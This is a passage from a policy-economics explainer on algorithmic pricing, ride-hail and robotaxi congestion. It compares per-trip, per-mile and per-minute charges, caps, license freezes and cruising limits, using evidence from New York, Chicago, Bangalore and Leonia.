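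| Calder-Wang and Kim's slides | $53 | 2019 | All RealPage customers |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $70 | 2023 | Users of the same program |

The Council also treated the two programs as separate groups, so the gap between $25 and $70 must have another cause. Rents were higher in 2023, and the Council used metropolitan-area averages, while Calder-Wang and Kim had data on individual buildings. The Council called its figures an approximation. The $25 estimate is better supported, at least for the period it covers.

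The $25 a month comes to about $1.26 billion a year across the 4.2 million apartments whose landlords use the software. (The paper reports $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly total of $105 million.) Neither this total nor the Council's includes higher rents at buildings without the software, so both could understate the cost to renters. But they far overstate the social loss, because most of the money is a transfer to landlords.

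### Two other explanations for the rents

Shared information might change rents even if landlords don't coordinate. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of information from that of coordination. The method calculates what apartments would have to cost landlords for the observed rents to be consistent with competition, whatever the landlords know about the market. If no plausible cost fits, information alone can't explain the rents.

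Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. In their model, tenants arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave. A full building can't take in tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so when most buildings are nearly full, they put little pressure on one another even without coordination. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, point out that US apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026 and that the best estimate of the rent increase is only about 1.5%.

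They also expect some benefits from the software. A landlord who can see that competitors have empty units will cut rent to compete. A landlord with a better forecast has less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of finding a richer tenant.

The point about full buildings explains well why the increase is small, but it is not a reason to think there was none, and 1.5% of the rent on 4.2 million apartments is still about a billion dollars a year. The predicted benefits fit the data less well. If they were the main effect, rents should fall and buildings should fill up as the software spreads, but Calder-Wang and Kim found the opposite in neighborhoods where many landlords used the same program. Froeb and Tschantz have also worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

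### Surge pricing

Ride-hail companies also run short of capacity when most nearby cars already have riders, and surge pricing raises fares at those times. Unlike coordinated rents, surge pricing can turn a social loss into a transfer.

In the earlier example, riders waited 15 minutes when requests overwhelmed a fleet of 100 cars. A high enough fare can cut the wait to 4.4 minutes while just as many people get a ride. Riders pay more instead of waiting longer. The extra money goes to the company or its drivers, whereas nobody benefited from the extra waiting.

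A smaller fare increase does even better, because the fleet can then serve over a quarter more riders, with waits of about 7 minutes. If the fare rises further, fewer people travel and the extra idle cars are mostly wasted. A company that maximizes profit has no particular reason to stop at the fare that serves the most riders.

This arithmetic assumes a fixed number of cars, as in a robotaxi fleet on a given evening. Higher fares may also bring out more human drivers, which shortens waits further but puts more cars on busy streets.

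Surge pricing excludes the people least willing to pay, who aren't necessarily those who need the ride least. Someone on a low income may turn down a $40 ride to a hospital while someone richer pays the same fare to go to a restaurant.

When people refuse a surge fare, the effect on everyone else depends on how they travel instead. In Henao and colleagues' Denver survey, about a third of ride-hail passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken public transport, but people who refuse a surge fare may choose differently.

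A person who switches to a half-empty train leaves more room on the road. One who squeezes onto a full bus slows it down and makes it less comfortable for the other passengers, and fares often surge at times when buses are also busy, such as after a concert. One who drives instead still puts a car on the road, and that car needs parking. A person who opens a competitor's app adds to the demand there, so the competitor can raise its own fare, as C did.

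## Charging operators for the cost

Surge fares discourage riders when cars are scarce. A charge can discourage an operator from empty driving in the same way when road space is scarce. In the earlier example, a fleet earned 4q − q²/2 dollars by circling q miles, every mile cost other people $1, and the operator chose 4 miles. If the city charges $1 a mile, the operator's profit becomes

4q − q²/2 − q,

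which is highest at 3 miles, the best number for society. The city doesn't have to see the dispatch code or say which mile to drop. The operator's system already weighs income against costs such as electricity and wear, and one of those costs has now gone up.

The charge also discourages only the miles that aren't worth driving. It raises the operator's cost from 21 cents a mile to $1.21, so a mile worth 60 cents becomes unprofitable, but one worth $3 is still profitable.

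All this assumes that the software's objective includes monetary costs. A dispatch system built to minimize riders' waiting time would not respond to the charge until the company added it to the objective, though a company that wants profit has a reason to do so. Navigation services are a harder case because they own no cars. Drivers would pay the charge, and the app would have to include it when comparing routes.

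### What the regulator has to know

If every mile does the same harm, the regulator doesn't need to know anything about the operator's profits. It has to estimate how long a mile of driving delays other people, what their time is worth, and what the noise and pollution cost. The value of time alone is open to a lot of dispute. *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an hour was worth $8 to travelers in the poorest fifth of Chicago's population and $57 to those in the richest fifth.

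When the harm depends on traffic, the regulator has to estimate it at the traffic level the charge will produce. On Pigou's two roads, the right toll is worth half an hour. A regulator that measured the delay before introducing the toll, with everyone on the narrow road, would set the toll at an hour. That would push everyone onto the long road, and the average trip would still take an hour. A city can avoid this mistake by starting with a low toll and adjusting it as traffic responds.

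An exact charge would vary with the street, the hour, the weather and nearby crashes. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, consider such a charge impractical because the prices would be hard to compute and to explain to drivers, and the city would have to track every car. These objections are weaker for a robotaxi fleet, whose operator already tracks its cars and whose software could handle thousands of prices. But the extra precision may add little benefit. In Almagro and colleagues' model, varying a road charge by time of day and between downtown and the rest of the city raised its benefits by only about 2%.

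The rate should also be lower for a fleet with a large share of a street's traffic, if the fleet already counts the delay to its own cars.

### When a cap is safer than a charge

A charge fixes the price of a mile but leaves the number of miles uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares the two approaches.

Suppose circling q miles earns the operator 2q − q²/2 dollars on a quiet night, 4q − q²/2 on a normal one and 6q − q²/2 on a busy one. The regulator has to set one rule for all three kinds of night, either a charge of $1 a mile or a cap of 3 miles.

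| Night | Miles driven with the charge | Miles driven with the cap | Best number if every mile costs others $1 | Best number if only miles after the third do harm, at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Busy | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The charge gives the best result every night if all miles are equally harmful, while the cap is best if the harm begins suddenly, as it might on a street close to gridlock. In that second case, the charge would let the operator drive two extra miles on a busy night and do $20 of damage.

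Weitzman's general result compares two slopes. Let b be the rate at which the value of another mile to the operator falls as it drives more, and e the rate at which the marginal external cost rises. If both change in a straight line, and the regulator's uncertainty about the value of a mile has variance σ², the expected advantage of a charge over a fixed quantity is

σ²(b − e) / (2b²).

A charge is safer when b is larger than e, and a fixed quantity is safer when e is larger.

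Uncertainty about how much harm driving does usually favors neither a charge nor a cap. A regulator that underestimates the harm will set the charge too low or the cap too high, and either mistake allows the same excess driving. But a cap has an advantage when driving does more harm at the times when it is more profitable. This is likely for a fleet, since a concert fills both its cars and the streets. A charge that rises at busy times removes much of this advantage.

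### Trips, miles, minutes and entries

New York charges $1.50 for each app ride in its congestion zone, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. Waymo averages 6.26 miles per trip in California, 2.9 of them empty. If a city charged Waymo the same fee, the company would pay $1.50 per trip whether it drove 2.9 empty miles or 5, so extra empty miles would not increase the fee.

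A charge of 24 cents a mile raises about as much as a $1.50 fee per trip, because 6.26 × $0.24 is $1.50. But about 70 cents of the mileage charge comes from empty miles, and the operator saves 24 cents for each empty mile it avoids. A fee per trip can reduce empty driving only by reducing the number of rides.

Even so, 24 cents is a low rate for a busy street. It raises the operator's cost to 45 cents a mile, so the operator still profits from driving the mile worth 60 cents, even though that mile costs other people $1.

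Operators could also avoid most of a per-mile charge by having their cars crawl, since a slow car covers few miles. On Millard-Ball's figures for San Francisco, a charge of 24 cents a mile would raise the hourly cost of cruising from $1.98 to about $4.07 at 14 km/h, but only from 48 cents to 78 cents at 2 km/h. Parking, at $2.94 an hour, would then cost less than normal cruising but still far more than crawling. A charge of 4.8 cents a minute, which equals 24 cents a mile at 12 mph, would add $2.88 an hour at any speed. Parking would then be cheaper than both if parked cars were exempt, but the city would have to tell a parked car from one stopped in traffic.

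A charge for entering a zone works for commuters, who typically drive in, park and drive out, but a taxi can pay once and then circle inside the zone all day.

| Charge | What an extra empty mile adds | How an operator could pay less |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 per trip | Nothing | Give fewer rides |
| 24 cents per mile | 24 cents | Drive fewer miles, or crawl |
| 4.8 cents per minute on the road | 24 cents at 12 mph, 48 cents at 6 mph | Park sooner |
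| $9 per day of entry | Nothing once inside | Keep cars inside the zone |

New York derives its per-trip fees from its entry charge. Ostrovsky and Yang explain that the review board behind the plan divided the daily charge for a car by the average number of trips that a taxi (12) or an app car (6) makes in the zone. At the current rates, a commuter pays $4.50 each way, while a taxi passenger pays 75 cents.

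Ostrovsky and Yang would charge hired cars $9 a trip, double the commuter's $4.50, because taxis and app cars are empty about half the time. They would prefer to charge by distance, but their distance charge applies to the part of the trip with a passenger, with an allowance for average empty mileage. An operator that halved its empty miles would pay the same as before, so the plan gives no individual operator a direct reason to reduce empty driving.

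### New York since January 2025

New York began charging vehicles that enter Manhattan below 60th Street on January 5, 2025. Cars pay $9 a day at peak times. App rides and taxi trips in the area had carried state surcharges of $2.75 and $2.50 since 2019, and the new fees came on top of those.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) used Google Maps data to compare speeds in New York with an estimate of what they would have been without the charge, and found that speeds in the charging zone rose by 11%. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, compared New York with other cities and put the increase at 15%.

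Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it. Uncharged trips vastly outnumber charged ones, so their small time savings made up most of the benefit. In the earlier version, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from spending the revenue.

The evidence on pollution is less consistent. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, but Harvey (*Congestion pricing is working in New York City*, 2025) reported on a study that found cleaner air across all five boroughs. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, 2026) found that ambulances responded faster. They relied on the zone's boundary because a new rule about which hospital to use would have distorted a simpler comparison. They argue that evaluations of congestion pricing that leave out emergency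 response understate its benefits.

None of this shows a change in how fleets operate. We can't tell from average speeds whether app cars cruised less between rides. Ostrovsky and Yang hired people to film traffic and count vehicle types before and after the charge began. On Fifth Avenue at 44th Street, private cars fell from 27% of traffic to 19%, while Uber and Lyft cars rose from 36% to 40%. Each count covers one hour on one morning, and the share of app cars could rise just because private cars left. But the prices would lead us to expect this shift. Ostrovsky and Yang assume that a 1% rise in fares reduces rides by 0.6%, so a $1.50 charge on a typical $40 ride would cut app rides by only about 2%.

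The charge clearly changed private driving and probably reduced demand for app rides a little, but it gave operators no direct reason to avoid driving without passengers. That is a serious gap, because the review board estimates that taxis and app cars make up 52% of traffic in the zone, compared with 35% for private cars and motorcycles.

### Chicago's ride-hail tax

Chicago put its charge on ride-hail alone and exempted taxis. From January 6, 2020, the tax on a solo ride starting or ending downtown rose from $0.72 to $3 on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the tax on a shared downtown ride rose to $1.25. Ride-hail cars had been taking up about 26 miles of downtown road space in a typical evening rush, according to the City of Chicago's *Congestion Pricing*. The city also needed money, and Streetsblog Chicago's *Once again Chicago leads the way passing a ride hail tax* (2019) reported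 that most of the projected $40 million a year would go toward the city's budget deficit.

Two studies compared the change in January 2020 with the change a year earlier, which removes the usual slump after the holidays. Their data ended in February 2020, before the pandemic. *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found that downtown pickups and drop-offs fell by 10.6%. Those for solo rides fell by 14.7%, while those for rides whose passengers agreed to share rose by 30.3%. *The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes* (Leccese, 2025) found a similar shift from solo to shared rides and no significant change in taxi trips.

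The studies disagree more about traffic. Liang and colleagues estimated speeds from the GPS signals of buses on 59 stretches of downtown street and found a rise of 0.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Leccese measured the speeds of ride-hail trips and found that those within the central business district became about 8% faster, saving 34 seconds a mile, with smaller improvements elsewhere. Both measures are imperfect because buses stop often and the tax could have changed which ride-hail trips people took. Collison's *The Impact of Ride-Sharing Taxes* also found fewer trips but no change in congestion. Even the time savings Leccese found are worth only about 19 cents per trip to ride-hail passengers, though that figure excludes the time saved by everyone else on the road.

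The tax changed the companies' prices and the mix of solo and shared rides, but its effect on empty driving is unknown. Collison found that the total short-term supply of ride-hail service did not change. If drivers worked the same hours and gave fewer rides, they must have spent more time without passengers, which would help explain why traffic barely improved. Leccese's monthly totals suggest that some drivers left, but the trip records don't identify drivers, so they can't confirm this.

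### Why charges may do less in Bangalore

Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, tested charges on commuters in Bangalore, India, to learn how much they valued their time and how easily they could shift their trips to another hour. A smartphone app recorded over 100,000 trips, according to Kreindler's 2018 draft, *The Welfare Effect of Road Congestion Pricing*. Commuters put a high value on saving driving time and were moderately inflexible about when they traveled.

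Kreindler then used these responses to simulate the best possible charges for the whole city. In the simulation, the charges reduced travel times only slightly and brought commuters small benefits, mainly because delay on Bangalore's roads rises moderately and linearly with traffic. Moving some cars out of the rush hour saves the remaining ones little time. In New York, by contrast, Cook and colleagues found that delay rises steeply with traffic, so a small drop in traffic increases speeds substantially.

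The Bangalore experiment involved individual commuters, so it provides no evidence about fleets. An operator might respond more to a charge than commuters do, because empty cars don't have to arrive by a set time. But this would bring little benefit on roads where removing a few cars barely changes anyone's speed.

### The best road charge for Chicago

Almagro and colleagues modeled how people in Chicago choose between cars, ride-hail, taxis and public transport, using travel data from January 2020. They estimated that the best uniform road charge was 38 cents a kilometer, or about 61 cents a mile, which would nearly double the cost of driving. About two thirds of the charge would cover congestion, and the rest pollution and other environmental harm. Its benefits would exceed its costs by $3.67 million a week. The best charge for entering downtown, $9.24, would produce a third of that net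 benefit.

Ride-hail trips were exempt from the road charge in these simulations and rose by about 4% as driving became more expensive. A city that charges private cars but not fleets may therefore give the fleets more business.

The model also supports keeping per-ride fees low. Almagro and colleagues calculated that the best ride-hail fare was only 1% above the actual one, because the companies were already collecting a markup almost as large as the ideal tax.

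The case for charging by the mile still holds, because a markup discourages rides but doesn't make an empty mile more expensive for the operator. A city could charge for every empty mile and refund the average charge on each ride, which would leave fares roughly where they were and still make extra empty driving costly.

### A simulated robotaxi operator facing penalties

No city has yet tested how a learning robotaxi system responds to such charges, but *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates the response. The simulated operator controls 850 cars in southern Manhattan, with demand based on taxi records from one afternoon and evening in 2013. Its software learns by trial and error to set fares and reposition empty cars. The regulator influences these decisions only by subtracting penalties from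 the profit that the software learns to maximize.

In one experiment, the operator paid a penalty for offering fares more than 20% above their historical level. The penalty grew with the excess and applied even if the traveler declined the ride. The table shows the results at different penalty rates. Each rate is the penalty per offer, in dollars, when the excess equals the historical fare.

| Penalty rate | Travelers offered excessive fares | Travelers choosing robotaxis | Travelers who gave up waiting | Repositioning trips | Operator's profit |
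|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | 309 | 1,896 | $129,500 |
| $1 | 17% | 75% | 379 | 1,928 | $128,700 |
| $5 | 6% | 77% | 601 | 1,946 | $127,000 |
| $10 | 1% | 77% | 667 | 1,961 | $126,500 |

At the highest rate, excessive fares almost disappeared, and the operator paid only $28 in penalties because it had changed its prices. But lower fares drew travelers away from public transport, the only alternative in the model. High fares had also limited demand in the evening rush, and without them more than twice as many people gave up after waiting too long for a car. Travelers gained on average, but some were worse off at peak times.

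The penalty corrected the harm it targeted but may have increased congestion, because more people rode in cars and the number of repositioning trips rose slightly. The simulation takes travel times from historical records, so its results leave out any delays caused by the additional cars.

A real operator might also respond less to penalties. At the two lower penalty rates, software trained without penalties earned slightly more when it faced them than software trained with them. The software trained with penalties had apparently become too cautious after paying large ones early in training.

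In the other experiment, Kügler and colleagues penalized the operator for serving less than 60% of travel requests in any of 12 districts. They compared fixed penalties with adaptive ones, which a second learning program adjusted every hour in each district. This program's score counted both the shortfalls in service and the size of the penalties. Adaptive penalties improved the score by up to 15.6% over fixed penalties of the same average size. At their strongest, however, both kinds cut the share of districts below the target from 26% to 16%.

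Shortages persisted in the evening rush, when 97% of the cars were in use. A higher penalty could not add cars, and the program learned to lower the penalty. An adaptive charge is useful when the operator has a better option, but otherwise it mostly collects money.

### Objections

#### Won't riders pay the charge anyway?

Leccese estimated that fares in Chicago rose by 104% of the tax increase downtown and 124% elsewhere, though both estimates are consistent with exactly 100%. Fares could rise by more than the tax if higher fares reduce rides, some drivers then earn less and leave, and the shortage of cars pushes fares up further. A robotaxi company has no drivers to lose, but it could respond by running fewer cars.

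A charge per trip works only if the operator passes it on to riders, because they have no reason to travel differently unless fares rise. A charge per mile also gives the operator a reason to change. Even if the operator adds the full $1.50 to an average fare, it can still save 12 cents a trip by driving half a mile less without a passenger.

#### Are the charges fair?

Almagro and colleagues found that road charges take a larger share of poorer travelers' benefits from travel if the city keeps the money. Refunding the money equally to all residents leaves the poorest fifth better off. Travelers as a group still lose slightly with a full refund, but they gain if the city first uses the revenue to make public transport nearly free and more frequent.

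Early evidence from New York is encouraging. Cook and colleagues found no significant harm to poorer areas, and speeds may have improved most in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods, according to the Public Policy Institute (2025). But that comparison covers only speeds, and a driver who pays $9 a day can still be worse off overall.

Fairness between payers is a separate problem. It's hard to justify charging a nurse who drives in from Queens six times as much per trip as a business traveler in a taxi. But higher taxi fees would hurt people who had bought medallions, or taxi licenses. Ostrovsky and Yang suggest compensating these owners with fixed annual payments, which wouldn't encourage them to drive more.

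#### What if politics keeps the rate too low?

New York's governor paused the congestion charge indefinitely in June 2024, and it began the following January at 60% of the planned rate. It is not scheduled to reach the full $15 until 2031. State law also forbids charging a passenger vehicle more than once a day for entering the zone.

A charge that is too low can still do a lot of good. In the circling example, a charge of 50 cents a mile, half the right amount, cuts circling from 4 miles to 3.5. This achieves three quarters of the possible benefit because the operator first gives up the miles worth least to it.

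## Limiting vehicles, cruising and access to streets

A city that can't charge enough for empty driving can limit it instead. In the circling example, where the operator earns 4q − q²/2 dollars from q miles, a cap of 3 miles leads to the same mileage as a charge of $1 a mile. The operator still maximizes profit and gives no more weight to other people's costs than before, but 3 miles is now the most profitable distance allowed.

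At the cap, profit would still rise at a rate of 4 − 3 = $1 a mile from driving farther. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the cap, and it measures how much the operator would gain by getting around it. Suppose cars can also circle just outside the capped district, where each mile costs an extra 50 cents because riders are farther away. Without the cap, the operator has no reason to send cars there. With it, the operator drives 3 miles inside and half a mile outside, so half of the driving removed from the district moves to other streets. A charge that applied only inside the district would also move some driving outside. The cap may still be worthwhile if the other streets are quiet.

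### New York's freeze on licenses

New York City's for-hire fleet, which includes Uber and Lyft cars but not yellow taxis, grew from fewer than 40,000 vehicles in 2010 to over 120,000 in 2019. Speeds in Midtown Manhattan fell from 6.1 mph in November 2010 to 4.3 mph in November 2018. In August 2018, the city froze new licenses for a year and ordered a study, which its Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation published as *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). The city has kept the freeze ever since, with exceptions such as wheelchair-accessible cars.

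The freeze took effect slowly. By May 2019 the fleet had grown by another 5,000 vehicles, because the city was still approving applications filed before the freeze. Owners also held on to licenses they could no longer replace, and the share that lapsed fell from about 33% to between 25% and 28%.

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) counted 103,618 vehicles, 14% fewer than the 120,126 in August 2019. Part of the decline came from owners who let their licenses expire during the pandemic, though the license freeze stopped most new cars from replacing theirs. Uber and Lyft trips rose 4.9% in the year to December 2025, while the fleet shrank slightly. The average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 a year later, within the usual range since 2018.

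A license cap limits the number of cars, but not where or how long they drive. The 2019 study's model predicted that cars would concentrate in the busiest part of Manhattan, where demand is strongest, and leave the rest of the city with less service. The table shows its predictions for the evening peak in 2020, compared with no new rules. In the table, "core" means Manhattan south of 96th Street.

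| Rule | For-hire vehicle hours in the core | Waits in the core | Waits elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on licenses at the August 2018 level | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Cruising limited to 31% of time in the core | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Both | −24% | +13% | +9% |

The predicted loss of service outside the core hasn't appeared yet. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Uber and Lyft trips fell by 6.1% in Manhattan and grew by 7.5% to 9.4% in each of the other four boroughs.

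The fall in Uber and Lyft trips in Manhattan probably doesn't mean that fewer people took rides. Uber now forwards many requests to yellow taxis, which have a separate licensing system and pay half the congestion fee per trip. In one recent month it forwarded over 800,000 requests from Manhattan, while Uber and Lyft trips there were down about 480,000 from a year earlier. Forwarding lets Uber keep serving Manhattan while using more of its limited supply of cars elsewhere. The city may also benefit if those taxis would otherwise have been cruising for passengers.

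Some of the cost of the freeze falls on drivers who have no vehicle license and must rent a licensed car. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) acknowledges that the freeze expanded the market for short-term rentals. It estimates that a gas-powered car costs its driver $1.03 a mile if rented and 75 cents if owned. Renters usually pay extra for flexibility, so the freeze probably explains only part of the difference.

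### A cruising cap that never took effect

In August 2019 the city adopted a rule to reduce the time ride-hail cars spent empty. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2019) required each large ride-hail company to keep cruising below 36% of its cars' time in the core during busy hours from February 2020, and below 31% from August 2020. Cruising meant all the time a car was available without a passenger, including the drive to a pickup. The average at the time was 41%.

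For a typical 20-minute ride, a car spent 8.3 minutes waiting for a request and 5.6 minutes driving to the pickup. To reduce the share of time without a passenger to 31%, a company would have had to cut those 13.9 minutes to 9. If pickups took as long as before, waiting would have had to fall to 3.4 minutes. But pickups would probably have taken longer, because fewer cars would have been idle.

If the number of rides stayed the same, this change would have cut the companies' vehicle hours in the core by about 14%. The city's model predicted a 21% cut, probably because the city assumed that some riders would switch to taxis, which the rule exempted, and that without the rule more cars would be cruising by 2020. For-hire vehicles made up nearly 30% of traffic in the core, so even the larger cut would have removed only about 6% of all traffic there.

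Because the limit was a percentage, a company could also meet it by giving more rides. Under the 31% limit, each extra hour with a passenger would have allowed another 27 minutes of cruising. In the city's model, the simulated companies cut fares to fill their cars, and moved cars out of the core only if that wasn't enough. If some of the new riders came from the subway, the percentage of time spent cruising would improve more than traffic would.

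The fine was $350 for every 100 hours over the limit, or $3.50 an hour. For a company slightly over the limit, the cap would have worked like a low charge, about a fifth of the $17.22 an hour the city wanted drivers to earn. A company more than 10% over the limit could lose its license, which was a stronger deterrent.

The city had also considered charging the companies for every minute their cars spent in the core. It calculated that a fee high enough to achieve a similar reduction could more than double the cost of a ride there. But the fee would also have applied to minutes with a passenger, so the comparison doesn't show that a charge on empty time alone would have failed.

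On December 23, 2019, Judge Lyle Frank of the New York Supreme Court annulled the cruising cap in *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn* (2019). Frank accepted that the city had the power to make such a rule but found this one arbitrary. The city had given little reason for setting the cap at 31%, had not shared its economic model with the companies and had left many objections unanswered. It had also blamed congestion on the time drivers spent waiting for a request, but its definition of cruising included the drive to the pickup.

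There was a good argument for including pickups, although Frank found none in the city's explanation. An empty car on its way to a rider takes up as much road as one looking for a request. If the rule had left pickups out, a company could have complied by accepting more distant requests, so that drivers spent less time waiting and more time driving to riders, as in a wild goose chase.

The ruling came before the first limit took effect, so there is no data on how well the cap would have worked. But Uber and Lyft had already begun locking drivers out of their apps at certain times and places, according to Engadget's *Judge strikes down NYC law limiting Uber and Lyft driver cruising time* (2019). When a company locks out an idle driver, the car no longer counts as cruising, even if it hasn't moved.

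### Paying drivers for idle time

New York's minimum pay rules, in effect since February 2019, also gave Uber and Lyft a reason to lock drivers out. The companies must pay a minimum for each mile and minute with a passenger, divided by a utilization rate, which is the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. If a trip is worth $20 before this adjustment and utilization is 50%, the driver gets $40, which also covers the waiting time. The city hoped that making idle drivers expensive would stop companies from recruiting more drivers than they needed.

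The city calculated utilization for the whole industry instead of for each company. Lyft had about a quarter of the market, so it got only about a quarter of the benefit of keeping its own drivers busier, much as a fleet operator counts only the delay it causes to its own vehicles. Uber complained that the rule held it responsible for Lyft's idle drivers, according to the Press Herald.

The formula also had a threshold of 53%. If utilization was at or above it in one calendar year, the companies divided pay by 58% in the next. If utilization was lower, they had to divide by the actual rate. A drop from 53% to 52.9% would raise the minimum pay for the $20 trip from $34.48 to $37.81, almost 10%. In the 12 months to April 2024, utilization was 53.3%, barely above the threshold.

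Around May 2024, the companies began another round of lockouts to raise utilization, the share of logged-in hours that drivers spend carrying passengers. For example, if drivers are logged in for 2 million hours and carry passengers for 1.06 million, utilization is 53%. Locking out idle drivers for 100,000 of those hours raises it to 55.8% without providing any more rides.

David Do, who headed the commission, testified that the main purpose of the lockouts was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate," according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). Bloomberg's investigation, described in the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, found lockouts at practically every hour of the week. Hundreds happened near surge zones, where riders were paying more because cars were scarce. The New York City comptroller projected that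 lockouts could cost drivers over $1 billion a year, in *Comptroller Lander, Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End to Uber, Lyft's Cruel Lockouts*.

It isn't clear whether the lockouts reduced traffic. A driver who loses access mid-shift may go home, switch to the other app or wait in the car for access to return.

New York City changed the rules in June 2025, effective August 1, according to the Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Van Hailin'*. The companies now divide per-minute pay by a fixed 53.3% and per-mile pay by a fixed 68.5%. They must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting access for a day, and a driver who logs in can generally stay available for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

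With fixed rates, pay rates no longer change automatically when companies lock drivers out or keep them busy, so the formula discourages idle time much less than before. The companies may still care about utilization because the commission can change the rates through a new rule.

| Period | Logged-in time with a passenger | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 58.9% | Before the pay rules, with four companies |
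| May 2023–April 2024 | 53.3% | No lockouts |
| January–August 2025 | 54.8% | Mostly before the new rules |

The last figure comes from AutoMarketplace (2025). The small rise since 2024 can't show that drivers were busier, because lockouts would also raise the figure. Weekly earnings before expenses rose modestly after the pay increase that came with the new rules.

A robotaxi company has no drivers to lock out, but it could mark a waiting car as out of service. A limit on empty time would be harder to evade if it covered every car on the street, whatever its status in the dispatch system. New York has moved partway toward this by requiring companies to report why each car became unavailable, with "supply management" as one of the possible reasons.

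### Where empty cars may wait

Residents tired of parked robotaxis may want to ban them from waiting at the curb. A ban would protect their parking spaces, but the operator would have to send the cars somewhere else.

In *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, Hubbard (2026) interviewed Michael Hyland, an engineer at UC Irvine, about a simulation by researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley. In the simulation, 1,700 robotaxis served 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When they could stop at the curb only to pick up or drop off passengers, they drove 564,650 km a day.

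Hyland said that the ban raised total mileage by 60%, which implies that the fleet drove about 353,000 km a day when waiting was allowed and that the ban added about 125 km a day per car. Hubbard instead wrote in a summary that allowing cars to wait reduced mileage by nearly 60%, which would leave only about 230,000 km a day. Hyland's version is more plausible because the lower total works out at about 3.4 km per trip, including empty driving, whereas Waymo's average ride in its first month of full-time commercial service in San Francisco was about 4.7 km, counting only the distance with a passenger aboard.

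The researchers took simulated ride-hail trips from the data company Replica and parking data from INRIX. They did not model congestion, so the simulation can't show how much the extra driving would slow other traffic.

The 60% figure also depends on what the cars do when they can't park. The simulation software gave each car short, fictitious trips around areas where it predicted demand. A real operator would compare this with renting garage space or returning to a depot, and would probably drive less. The simulation is good evidence that a ban on waiting adds driving, but 60% may be too high for an operator with cheap off-street parking.

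Waymo proposed the research and helped design the experiments, which is some reason for caution because the company wants access to the curb. Hyland said the researchers made the final choices, used no Waymo data and did not rerun the experiments with Waymo's input. The direction of the result is unsurprising in any case.

Mileage rose much less when the researchers barred waiting only in carefully chosen places. A city could therefore keep robotaxis from waiting at its most crowded curbs and let them wait nearby, although residents of those nearby streets would then have more robotaxis parked there.

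### Closing streets to through traffic

When a street is closed, a navigation app still calculates the fastest route for its user, but with fewer streets available.

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile from the George Washington Bridge to Manhattan. Its police chief said navigation apps were sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had only 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 streets to most nonresidents at rush hour. Violators faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018).

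Brazeal (2018) reported in *Roads for Residents Only* that Leonia's closures calmed traffic, though local shops complained of losing customers. The town's attorney said that Leonia had never enforced the closures, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. If both accounts are right, road signs and navigation apps probably accounted for most of the effect. An app that marks a street as closed will stop sending drivers there even if the police don't enforce the closure.

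The closures may also have moved traffic to other towns or back to the highways. Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day, sued because the closures forced commuters into the traffic headed for New York. The closures could have raised or lowered total delay, because closing a shortcut can speed up traffic, as in Braess's example, or leave useful road space unused.

In August 2018 a judge annulled the closures because they affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained the state's approval. The judge also told the town to inform navigation apps that the streets were open. Leonia adopted revised closures the next month. An appeals court later ruled for Leonia, finding that the state had not adequately investigated the revised closures (CBS News, *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*). The state investigated again and rejected the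 closures in October 2020, and the appeals court upheld that decision in April 2022.

By then Leonia was also citing three years of traffic counts to support the closures, but the state's own counts indicated that drivers cutting through to the bridge did not cause the town's rush-hour traffic patterns. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey also noted in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022) that the town still relied on a traffic report from 1998, long before navigation apps. The opinion gives no numbers from either set of counts, so it doesn't show how much traffic the apps had added or how much the first closures removed.

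### Caps on robotaxi fleets

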